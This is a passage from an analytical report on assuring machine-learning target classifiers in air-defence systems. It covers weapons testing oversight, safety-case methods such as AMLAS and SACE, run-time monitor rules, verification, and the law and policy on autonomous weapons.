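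Part of the cut was later reversed. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, shows that the testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. For example, it dropped one air-to-air missile because the missile's development had stabilised.

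GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The armed services still run their own tests, so having fewer overseers does not necessarily mean fewer trials, but it gives the service that wants a weapon more say over what counts as a good result. According to Hawley, when the Army asked to release new Patriot software, it mostly ignored the human-performance problems its test had found, which suggests why a second opinion is worth having.

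DOT&E has also promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals to support faster weapons buying, and wants to merge the separate stages of testing by manufacturers, developers and soldiers. It could gain useful data by looking at systems earlier. But evidence from a manufacturer's demonstration may then count as if independent testers had produced it.

### Published results, and what stays secret

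The published results for air defence are mixed. DOT&E credits American regional missile defences with a demonstrated ability to stop small numbers of medium-range missiles and representative raids by short-range ones. The systems also operated through the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, and analysis of real combat has proved very useful for improving their software. Combat provides conditions that no test can match, but nobody controls the mix of tracks, and some may never be identified.

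In December 2024 DOT&E refused to approve the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency has since begun planning more frequent tests. DOT&E staff observed only five of the year's 22 missile-defence events, although many of the others did not need its approval.

The results for Aegis are less reassuring. In March 2025 the cruiser USS Chosin, of the same class as the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, took part in tracking exercises. In some of them, it shared sensor data with a destroyer over a network. The exercises revealed performance problems in Aegis and the network, and the ship's mechanical and electrical trouble then shortened the test. DOT&E judges one recent version of Aegis unsuitable for operations because it is not reliable enough or available often enough. The office says it has too little data to judge how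 effective the wider series is.

Much of the detail is classified. The public article on Aegis doesn't say how often the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat. DOT&E's assessment of how effective one version of Aegis is remains classified, as does its fuller report on missile defence. The April 2025 assessment of LTAMDS, the Army's new air-defence radar, is classified too, and so will be the report that informs the radar's deployment to Guam, according to DOT&E.

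*Army Successfully Demonstrates LTAMDS 360° Engagement Capability at White Sands Missile Range*, published by DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, describes a test in which the LTAMDS radar detected, tracked and classified a stand-in for an attacking aircraft or cruise missile, and a Patriot interceptor destroyed it. The test shows that the parts can work together, but statistically, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

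Keeping a radar's weaknesses secret makes sense, but hiding how many friendly aircraft took part in the tests is harder to justify. That number alone would not reveal a weakness, and outsiders could use it to work out the lowest failure rate the tests could have demonstrated.

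## How can a system be trusted if it cannot be fully inspected?

The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook recommends a structured argument that engineers call a safety case. Regulators already require safety cases in fields such as nuclear energy and air traffic control. A safety case gives reasons for relying on the whole system in a stated setting, even though an opaque classifier within it remains opaque. Some of those reasons can come from simpler parts that people can inspect, such as a rule that stops the launcher from firing.

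### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of templates for safety arguments for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. In their scheme, a claim is a statement about the system, evidence is the facts offered for that claim, and an argument explains why those facts support it. An unjustified claim counts as an assumption. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to check, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they have evidence that bears directly on each one.

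One narrow claim might be that a battery's radar measures an aircraft's direction to within one degree. The evidence could be 500 flights by aircraft that recorded their own positions, and the argument could be that those flights covered the same distances and weather as the battery's sector. The case would also have to include the assumption that the crew resets the radar's reference to north after every move. The Iranian crew that shot down PS752 had not done so. Even perfect test results would not have shown that the radar was accurate that morning, but anyone who had read the assumption would have known to check its alignment.

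Bloomfield and colleagues also write possible objections, which they call defeaters, into the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a logged error of 100 degrees. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the fact that all 500 flights took place in clear weather. Engineers then answer each defeater or leave it in the argument as a known doubt. Researchers are still working out how to combine several doubts into one level of confidence, so people often have to judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

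### AMLAS, for the learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method has six stages that run alongside development. It could be applied to a network that classifies tracks.

The first stage begins with the hazards of the whole weapon. If the battery must not fire at airliners, engineers work out how the network could cause it to do so and how far they must rely on the network to prevent it. They can rely on the network less if a conventional component can also stop the launch. They should also allow for automation bias before they count the crew as a safeguard.

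In the second stage, they set a measurable limit on the hazard, such as wrongly nominating no more than one airliner in 100, in rain as well as in clear weather. Some errors matter more than others. In the guidance's example, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 is in more danger than one that reads it as 30.

The third stage covers the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting kidney failure that doctors would use on both men and women, although 93.6 per cent of its training data came from men. A classifier trained only on the traffic at one airport could have a similar gap. Developers use one set of data for training, another for their own tests and a third for the final verification.

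In the fourth stage, developers train the network and log their choices, including the threshold at which a track counts as a missile. In the fifth stage, people independent of the developers verify the network on data the developers have not seen. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that these data contain more of the difficult cases than real traffic does. Testing on such data is a good way to find faults, but the resulting error rate is not the rate to expect in service.

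In the sixth stage, engineers install the network in the real equipment. They check their assumptions about the sensors and the computer, test the combined system and arrange to monitor it in use. They also predict what errors the network will make and plan how the rest of the system will respond. A finding at any stage can send them back to an earlier one.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a safety case for a system that brakes a car for pedestrians, and reports that a full application of AMLAS produces 34 pieces of evidence. Other teams have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues claim only that such studies give some evidence that the method is applicable. Engineers can evidently follow it, but that does not mean it reduces accidents. The method also takes the acceptable level of risk as given, so a team could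 complete all six stages correctly for a weapon whose risk target was far too lax.

### SACE, for the whole weapon

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is a companion method for the system around the network, and it has eight stages. It covers autonomous systems in general, so the right-hand column is this report's application of it to air defence.

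| SACE stage | Question for an air-defence battery |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | In what airspace, weather and traffic will it work? |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | When could firing, or holding fire, kill the wrong people? |
| 3. Safe operating concept | How must the battery behave to prevent that? |
| 4. Safety requirements | What must each part do as a result? |
| 5. Design | Does the design allow the parts to do it? |
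| 6. Hazardous failures | What new failures does the design introduce? |
| 7. Operation out of context | What happens when conditions leave the stated range? |
| 8. Verification | What evidence shows that the battery meets the requirements? |

The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. It divides into two claims, that the system is safe within its stated operating conditions and that it is safe outside them. The second requires the system to recognise when it is leaving those conditions. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit to allow for measurement errors. The system should also avoid switching back and forth at the boundary. An air-defence battery tested with up to 20 tracks at once could likewise leave automatic mode at 16 and return only when the number falls to 12.

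The system then needs a way to keep the risk as low as possible. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun and wait for commands. A battery under attack has no such safe state, because holding fire can also kill. Handing control to the crew is also risky. Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which a driver needed about 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. The task is different, but a crew that took as long would have about 12 of its 47 seconds left.

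SACE leaves out two things that matter in air defence. It assumes somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it does not specifically cover several autonomous systems working together, as networked batteries do.

### The case that assumed safety

Critics say safety cases invite confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among several complaints, along with poor handling of uncertainty. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for ways to do so, and will find more hazards if asked to show that it is unsafe.

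In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than thirty years, so they missed a fire hazard that had been there for most of that time.

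Bloomfield and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending defeaters and a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. But people who believe a weapon is safe can write weak objections and answer them easily. The counter-case is more useful if its writers work for somebody else and have access to the test failures. Bloomfield and colleagues took their own drafts to two workshops with outside experts from the United States and Germany.

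Safety cases for military machine learning are at an early stage. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has informed Dstl's guidance. Murali (2026), an engineer at Thales UK, outlined how to align machine learning for naval cameras with AMLAS in the talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, with stricter assurance as people move from approving each step to supervising. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Royal Navy safety case has two halves. One certifies that equipment is "safe to operate", and the other declares that trained people will "operate safely". The paper examines how to merge the two for autonomous weapons. The division becomes awkward when a weapon selects its own targets, because the equipment then does part of what a trained sailor used to do. None of these works gives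 outsiders an air-defence battery's safety case to check.

### Limits on where, when and at what to fire

A commander or engineer can restrict what a battery does without knowing how its classifier works. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Limit | Example | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Fire only within a 20 km sector | Correct position and alignment | A misaligned radar shifts the sector |
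| Time | Automatic mode ends after two hours | A working clock and a crew to renew it | It ends in the middle of an attack |
| Height | No automatic fire above 5,000 m | Correct height data | A missile comes in higher |
| Speed | Automatic fire only above 600 m/s | Correct speed data | Slower missiles and drones get through |
| Target type | Automatic fire only at ballistic missiles | A correct label | A mislabelled aircraft qualifies |

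Each limit guarantees something definite if the data behind it are right. With the speed limit in force, the battery could not automatically fire at the descending jet from the earlier example, which was flying at 250 metres per second, however high the network's confidence that it was a missile. The limit on target type is the weakest because it depends on the label that is in doubt. On Hawley's account, none of these limits would necessarily have saved Nathan White's F/A-18, because the battery was firing at a false missile track.

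Wood and Rebera object more generally that if users of an opaque system don't know which mistakes it can make, they may be unable to choose limits that prevent them. This is true of limits aimed at a particular fault, but a limit on time or area reduces the number of friendly aircraft that the system can harm, even through unknown faults. If a battery is in automatic mode for two hours a day instead of 24, and traffic is steady, about a twelfth as many aircraft pass it in that mode.

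### A rule that overrides the classifier

A run-time monitor can be more selective than a fixed limit, because it checks each track as it appears. Suppose a learned classifier may nominate targets, but a separate rule blocks automatic fire at any track that behaves like an airliner. The rule applies to a track that

- flies at between 60 and 300 metres per second,
- has descended no faster than 40 metres per second in the last minute, and
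- is above 500 metres or inside a published landing corridor.

The crew can still fire at a blocked track, but only if someone gives the order. The thirteen-number network gave a score of 73 per cent "missile" to the airliner that lost cabin pressure and dived. That airliner was flying at 200 metres per second and descending at 30, so the rule would have blocked automatic fire at it as long as it was still above 500 metres. The jet with the dead transponder was descending at 60, so the rule would not have blocked automatic fire at it.

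The safety case's main claim would be that, at this site and with this software version, the battery in automatic mode fires at airliners no more often than a stated limit and still engages a stated share of attackers. Several narrower claims would support it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier wrongly nominates at most 1% of airliners | Results on recorded traffic that the developers have not seen | The recordings contain few emergencies |
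| The rule misses at most 1% of those airliners | Civil flight records compared with the three conditions | The battery's radar may be less accurate than the records |
| No launch signal can bypass the rule in automatic mode | Inspection of the code and wiring, and tests on a real launcher | A maintenance setting may switch the rule off |
| One fault rarely defeats both layers | A list of shared parts, and tests with deliberate radar faults | Testers may not have thought of the fault |
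| The crew can deal with blocked tracks in time | Timed exercises with large raids | The crew may have known the script |
| Each new version still meets these claims | Repeated tests and version records | A unit may install an urgent update early |

Engineers can check the third claim, about the rule, almost completely because the rule is only a few lines long. They cannot check the first claim, about the classifier, as thoroughly, so it helps that the rule still blocks the shot when the classifier fails for a reason nobody understands. But the rule would have helped the airliners shot down in 1988 and 2020 only by warning the launch crews, since neither launch was automatic.

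The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues contains three kinds of guard, which cover the system's behaviour, its environment and its health. The airliner rule would be a behaviour guard. The cruiser USS Gettysburg would have benefited from a health guard that detected its failing IFF equipment and alerted the watchstanders. Wood and Rebera accept that a machine may sometimes be the right overseer, since it doesn't get tired or distracted, but point out that it cannot respond to anything its designers were unable to write down.

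### When one fault defeats both layers

If the classifier wrongly nominates 1 per cent of airliners, and the rule independently misses 1 per cent of those, both fail for 0.01 × 0.01 of all airliners, or 1 in 10,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. Say that 10 per cent of the classifier's errors come from faults that also defeat the rule, and that the rule misses 1 per cent of the rest. The joint rate is

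0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.00109

or about 11 in 10,000, eleven times as many. Among 30,000 airliners, the battery would wrongly fire at about 33 instead of three. Even three would be intolerable in practice, but the ratio would be the same with lower error rates for the classifier.

| Share of classifier errors that also defeat the rule | Rule misses 1% of the rest | Rule misses 0.1% of the rest |
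|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 2.0 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10.9 in 10,000 | 10.1 in 10,000 |

In the bottom row, making the rule ten times as reliable hardly reduces the total. Engineers would do better to find out what the two layers share. Here both get their speed and descent readings from the same radar, so interference that makes a level airliner appear to dive at 60 metres per second could give both the same false reading. A second radar or the airliner's own position broadcasts would help more than a more reliable rule. But if software combines the two radars' readings before either layer receives them, a fault in that software could still affect both layers.

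Repeated looks with the same sensor have a similar weakness. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose network detects pedestrians correctly in only 80 per cent of single video frames, so the car checks several frames and goes by the majority. If errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. But frames taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same picture, and if fog hides a pedestrian in one, it probably hides them in all five.

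Testers can estimate how often the classifier and the rule fail together by counting how many of the classifier's errors the rule also missed. To be reasonably confident that the rule misses less than 1 per cent of these errors, they would need to check about 300 and find that it missed none. If the classifier is wrong about one airliner in 100, collecting 300 errors would take about 30,000 airliners.

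### The missile that flies like an airliner

A jet-propelled attack drone flying at 150 metres per second at an altitude of 3,000 metres meets all three conditions of the rule. The battery would correctly track and nominate it, then wait for the crew.

If 10 of every 100 attacking weapons resemble airliners in this way, and the crew gets to only half of those in time during a large raid, the rule lets through five weapons that the battery would otherwise have engaged. It also prevents about 89 wrong shots for every 10,000 airliners that pass, cutting them from 100 to 11. If a commander counts an airliner and an attacking weapon as equally serious losses, the rule is worth having once about 560 airliners pass for every 100 weapons. If an airliner counts as ten weapons, about 56 airliners are enough.

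With the civil airspace closed, the rule would let five weapons through and save no airliners. Closing the airspace, which Iran failed to do in 2020, is therefore the better protection when a state can do it in time. But a crew has to be sure that every airliner has left before it switches the rule off. An enemy who learns the rule can design weapons to fit it, so the share that gets through would probably soon rise above 10 per cent.

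### Abstaining from a judgement

A classifier can also abstain, returning no label and passing the track to a person. One way to decide when it should abstain is to measure how far a new track is from the nearest one in the training data.

On the scales used for the thirteen-number network, the diving airliner has a speed of 0.20 and a descent of 0.30. Suppose the nearest example is an ordinary landing, with 0.08 and 0.04. The distance between them is

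√((0.20 − 0.08)² + (0.30 − 0.04)²) = 0.29

If the software abstains at any distance above 0.2, it returns no label for the diving airliner, and the launcher never receives the wrong label. The jet with the dead transponder is at 0.25 and 0.60. If the training data include a missile at 0.30 and 0.65, the distance between them is only 0.07, so the software still labels the jet a missile. Abstention therefore prevents errors only when an unfamiliar object's data differ enough from what the network has learned.

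Bloomfield and colleagues discuss conformal prediction, a method that offers a firmer guarantee. It gives each track a set of possible labels, and can guarantee that the set includes the right one for, say, 95 per cent of tracks on average. If the set contains both "aircraft" and "missile", the system abstains. The guarantee holds only if new tracks come from the same mix as the tracks used to set the method up, and an enemy with a new weapon breaks that condition. Because the guarantee is an average over all tracks, the set could also include the right label for nearly all missiles but omit it for far more than 5 per cent of airliners.

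The crew has to handle the tracks that the classifier declines to classify. If it abstains on 2 per cent of 1,000 tracks, the crew gets 20, which may be manageable over an evening. In a raid by fifty drones of a type nobody has seen before, the classifier might abstain on all fifty within a minute.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, whereas a test can only try some of those inputs. The thirteen-number network is small enough to verify by hand. The property to verify is that the network never labels a landing airliner a missile when the airliner does not answer the IFF query. "Landing" here means a speed of 60 to 90 metres per second, a descent of 0 to 5 metres per second and a course at least 3° away from the battery.

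Each of the two intermediate units is either zero or active, which gives four cases. In each case, the output z depends on the inputs through a simple sum, so one can calculate an upper limit for z.

| Active units | z is at most | Score is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.90 | 29% |
| Only u₁ | −0.25 | 44% |
| Only u₂ | −0.12 | 47% |
| Both | −0.21 | 45% |

The score stays below 50 per cent in every case, so the network classifies every such landing as an aircraft. Trial landings could not prove this, however many were run. But the proof does not cover the diving airliner, which is outside the stated range. If the range is extended to 250 metres per second, the property fails, because an airliner flying past at that speed and descending at 5 metres per second scores 51 per cent "missile". Such a counterexample is often the most useful result of verification, because developers can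 then correct the network or restrict its use.

The number of possible cases doubles with each unit added to a network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University verified properties of the networks for ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones steering advice to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units, giving 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Their method, Reluplex, avoided examining most of them, but some checks still took many hours, and a few ran out of time. The work was a landmark because earlier methods had handled only much smaller networks.

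Verification has improved a good deal since then. Tools in the field's yearly competition have verified image networks with millions of weights, generally for very small changes to one picture. In mid-2025, Paterson and colleagues still judged that such techniques did not scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. The properties being verified can also be hard to relate to the real world. Hawkins and colleagues note in AMLAS that proving a network labels images correctly when every pixel changes by less than 0.06 does little to show how it will perform in rain. The tool DeepCert addresses this by checking how much simulated fog a network can tolerate, which is more useful if the simulated fog resembles real fog.

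For air defence, this suggests verifying small networks that work on speed, height and course, and relying on tests and monitors for large ones that work on images. Even a complete proof assumes that the inputs are correct and that the property proved is the one that matters. A proof about how a network treats landing aircraft would still hold if the battery were misaligned, but it would not protect an aircraft whose course the battery therefore measured wrongly.

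### Recording and replay

A recorder can make a mistake less likely to happen again, although it does not prevent the first one. Engineers can use the stored inputs, weights and settings to repeat a decision, but some processors add numbers in a varying order, and the tiny differences this causes could change the label of a track very close to the threshold. Engineers can avoid this by making the software use a fixed order, which usually slows it down.

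The inputs to the classifier take up little space, but an investigator who suspects interference needs the radar signal itself. A receiver that takes 100 million samples a second, at four bytes each, produces about 35 terabytes a day. A battery could instead keep only the last ten minutes, which is 240 gigabytes, and save that data permanently whenever something important happens. Blocked shots, abstentions and disagreements between sensors should trigger a save as well as launches, because otherwise the unit will lose the data on every aircraft it nearly fired at.

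Developers can also use stored tracks to test each new version of the software on every past near miss and see whether it repeats the old mistakes. But replay cannot show what would have happened next if the software had behaved differently, because the pilot and the crew might have reacted differently too.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes careful record-keeping for Athena AI, which labels people and objects on the battlefield. The team can trace each network to its training data, settings, results on unseen footage and the standard it had to pass. A co-author works for the company that makes Athena AI, and no outsider has checked the records for this article, but they are the kind an investigator would need.

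### Trust in stages

Armed forces can give a system more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. New software could start in a shadow deployment, running on live radar data while the crew relies on an established system. Next it could advise the crew, then prepare shots for the crew to approve, and finally fire automatically at one type of target for limited periods. AMLAS gives a civilian example in which a hospital uses diagnostic software for six months while doctors make every decision.

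How often the crew agrees with the software is poor evidence for moving to the next stage, because a crew that approves everything would give the software a perfect record. During the shadow stage, operators could record their own judgement before they see the software's label, and the unit could later compare both with flight plans and position broadcasts. The unit should also decide in advance which results would move the system back a stage, since that decision is harder once people are used to the new arrangement.

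Experience with a system in the field justifies more trust in it only under similar conditions. Because of its experience with Scuds in 1991, the Army trusted Patriot's automatic mode too much in 2003. The Nimrod's engineers made much the same mistake because the aircraft had been flying for thirty years.

### New versions

An update can invalidate evidence that took years to collect, so under AMLAS engineers repeat the deployment stage for every update. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a network keeps the same design but has to fit a smaller computer. The conversion stores its weights less precisely, so engineers verify it again on the real hardware.

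The airliner rule makes the system easier to recheck after an update. If developers retrain the classifier and leave the rule alone, the evidence that no launch signal can bypass the rule remains valid, provided nobody has changed the connections. They still have to repeat the tests of the classifier's error rate and of the errors that get past both layers. If they change the classifier and the rule together, they have to make almost the whole case again, and a new fault is harder to trace.

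Roberson and colleagues say that the legal and ethical framework for Athena AI comes up for review every six months. A network that changes more often needs further reviews, depending on what has changed, as well as scheduled ones.

Delaying an update is also dangerous if the enemy has a new drone that the old version misses. A force can limit the risk of updating by running the new version in shadow mode first, then installing it at one battery, and by keeping the old version ready to restore. A unit that can restore the old version within minutes can risk an urgent update sooner than one that has to wait for an engineer.

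## What do law and military policy require?

No treaty on the law of war requires a weapon to be explainable. A rule can require people to understand how a system works, to be able to predict its effects, or only to keep a human responsible for its use. A commander may be able to predict an opaque network's effects quite well within tested limits, and a state can name an officer responsible for a system that nobody understands or can predict. Most existing rules concern effects and responsibility, so opacity is a legal problem mainly when it prevents people from judging the effects.

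### Three duties in one protocol

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain is a party to it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, although customary law, which binds states without a treaty, includes many of the same rules. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so launching an interceptor counts as an attack.

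Article 36 requires a state to review any new weapon it develops or acquires and determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer could therefore accept a battery's automatic mode over closed airspace and reject it beside a working airport. The article does not prescribe a method, so the reviewer can approve software that nobody can explain. But the reviewer needs to know what the weapon will do, and with a learned classifier most of that knowledge has to come from tests.

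William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that someone reviewing a weapon has to consider only the circumstances in which the state intends to use it. He adds that the state needs further legal advice if those circumstances change. The circumstances can change without anyone deciding to change them, as they did for Patriot's automatic mode.

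Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective or "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". This amounts to requiring predictable effects, but the article sets no acceptable error rate. If the classifier that flagged about ten harmless tracks for every ten hostile ones were mistaking airliners for missiles, a battery that fired automatically at every flagged track would attack airliners about as often as missiles. Its commander could hardly claim to have limited its effects. The same software might be lawful if the airspace were closed. A lawyer could distinguish the two cases by the error rates and the air traffic, without examining the model's weights.

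Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also take care in choosing their weapons, and someone must cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" is usually taken to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A radio call may be feasible for a crew with 47 seconds and one track, but little is feasible in two seconds. The planners had hours, so they could have obtained flight schedules, loaded the IFF codes and chosen a safer mode.

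Of the three articles, Article 57 comes closest to requiring that people understand the system. An officer who doesn't know that the software confuses descending jets with missiles cannot take sensible precautions against that error.

These articles are not straightforward to apply to an airliner, because they were written mainly to protect civilians on land. Article 49 leaves the law of fighting at sea and in the air otherwise unchanged, so a lawyer could dispute whether Article 51(4) covers an airliner in flight. Article 57(4) covers operations in the air, but it requires "all reasonable precautions", a standard slightly less demanding than "feasible", according to a 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The gap probably matters little in practice. Customary law also protects civilian aircraft, and airliners deserve particular care according to a 2009 manual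 on air and missile warfare written by legal experts.

Article 58 also requires a state defending its own territory to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of the fighting as far as it feasibly can. The ICRC considers this duty customary law. It would be a natural basis for arguing that Iran should have closed its airspace on the night its forces shot down PS752, however one judges the operator's actions.

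### Can test results replace an explanation?

Boothby asks whether good test results are enough to justify using a system if nobody knows how it turns its data into an answer. He worries that the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning may later produce a disastrous answer. The thirteen-number network had this weakness, since it handled ordinary landings correctly but classified a diving airliner as a missile.

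There is a good case for accepting test results anyway. The law of attack is mostly about effects, which tests measure. In other fields where lives are at stake, people already rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Armed forces also rely on gunners' snap judgements, which nobody can fully explain.

Boothby accepts that people make mistakes too, and more of them as war gets faster. But he thinks people can identify, understand and learn from a human error, while with AI they may find out what went wrong too late or not at all. This is only partly convincing. Investigators never established why the crew of the Vincennes reported a climbing airliner as descending, and they could not recreate the crew's state of mind to find out, whereas engineers who have kept a network's weights and inputs can rerun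 its decision as often as they like.

Boothby's own requirements for testing provide a better argument against relying on it. In the Lieber Institute article, he writes that testers need a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly, including bias, hacking, corrupted software and manufacturing faults, and must test for all of them. They must also check whether the system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed. Nobody can be sure that the list is complete for an opaque network, because understanding how the network works is one of the main ways to find out what belongs on the list. The problem grows when several AI systems use one another's outputs, as they may in a networked air defence. Engineers who can explain each system may still be unable to explain the combined result.

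Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests that they set different thresholds for different uses. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a score of ten out of ten. For a battery near an airport, the threshold might be no more than one wrong engagement for every 100,000 passing airliners. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that threshold, testers would need about 300,000 independent passes without a wrong engagement, which could take years.

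Test results can probably substitute for an explanation when the permitted use is narrow, the tests cover it, and a simple constraint, such as a speed limit or the airliner rule, keeps the system within that use. They are a poor basis for a general permission to fire. Boothby also notes that a commander is entitled to assume that a weapon issued by the state is lawful, within any limits set by the weapon review or the instructions for use. That seems fair to commanders, but only if they are told what those limits are.

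### American and British policy

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. ARI still described that version as current policy in April 2026. Under the directive, weapon designs must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and a commander can exercise judgement by choosing the sector, the hours and the type of target, without anyone approving each shot.

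The directive is stricter about predictability. Testing must show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon's controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", but this does not require operators to understand how the software reaches a classification.

New autonomous weapons generally also need approval from senior officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts supervised systems that engage objects "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed bases, ships or vehicles. Phalanx on a warship and a Patriot battery defending an air base against missiles both fit this description closely. It is less clear whether a crewed aircraft counts as an object for this purpose.

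The exemption makes sense for defences that have to react in seconds, and they still need testing and legal review. But it depends on what the weapon defends and how people supervise it, not on whether its software is written by hand or learned. A service might therefore replace a readable classifier in an exempt system with an opaque one without having to submit the change for senior review.

Britain's equivalent, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and covers AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It puts into practice the ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence published in 2022. One of them is that AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". This comes much closer to requiring understanding than anything in the three articles, but its effect depends heavily on who counts as relevant. A lenient official could decide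 that a classifier meets the requirement if the engineers understand it, even if the crew does not.

| Rule | Must people understand the system? | Must its effects be predictable? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No | Enough for a legal judgement | The state |
| Article 51(4) | No | Yes | Whoever attacks |
| Article 57 | Enough to take precautions | As far as feasible | Planners and commanders |
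| Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators must understand the controls | Yes, as shown by tests | Commanders and operators |
| JSP 936 | Yes, "appropriately" | Yes, through evidence of reliability | People the ministry names |

The two policies also differ in scope. The American directive applies to Patriot's automatic mode even if every rule is hand-written. The British policy applies to AI, which officials have defined more broadly at some times than at others, and a ministry could reasonably conclude that the policy doesn't cover a hand-written classifier, no matter how poorly its crew understands it.

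### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

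Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, but large majorities have little effect under a consensus rule.

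On 4 September 2026, the experts adopted a set of agreed elements to work from. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, would have banned the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The wording closely follows Article 51(4), and the July draft contained the same ban. The ban can rule out an opaque weapon, but only because nobody can foresee what the weapon will do.

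The experts found it harder to agree on explanations. The July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In the final week, Britain told the group that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning. It suggested keeping explainability and dropping traceability, which in AI usually means being able to reconstruct how a system produced its output. The exchange is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript.

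The next draft instead kept traceability and dropped explainability, and Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots both objected, as another United Nations transcript shows. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had also replaced a requirement that people understand the system with one that it "can be understood", telling the meeting that understanding was difficult to ensure (United Nations transcript of 3 September). His summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, uses the same phrase and does not mention explainability.

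Patriot in 2003 would arguably have met the new wording, because its engineers could understand the rules even if its crews did not.

Existing air-defence systems seem to fall within the experts' definition. Just before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function (United Nations transcript of 4 September). On that reading, a Patriot battery might meet the definition even in semi-automatic mode, because it can fire automatically. The chair also distinguished between a particular group of targets chosen by personnel and a class of targets within which the system chooses. An order to engage three named tracks would be an example of the first. Permission to fire at any ballistic missile in the sector would be an example of the second, and only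 this kind of targeting clearly makes the weapon autonomous.

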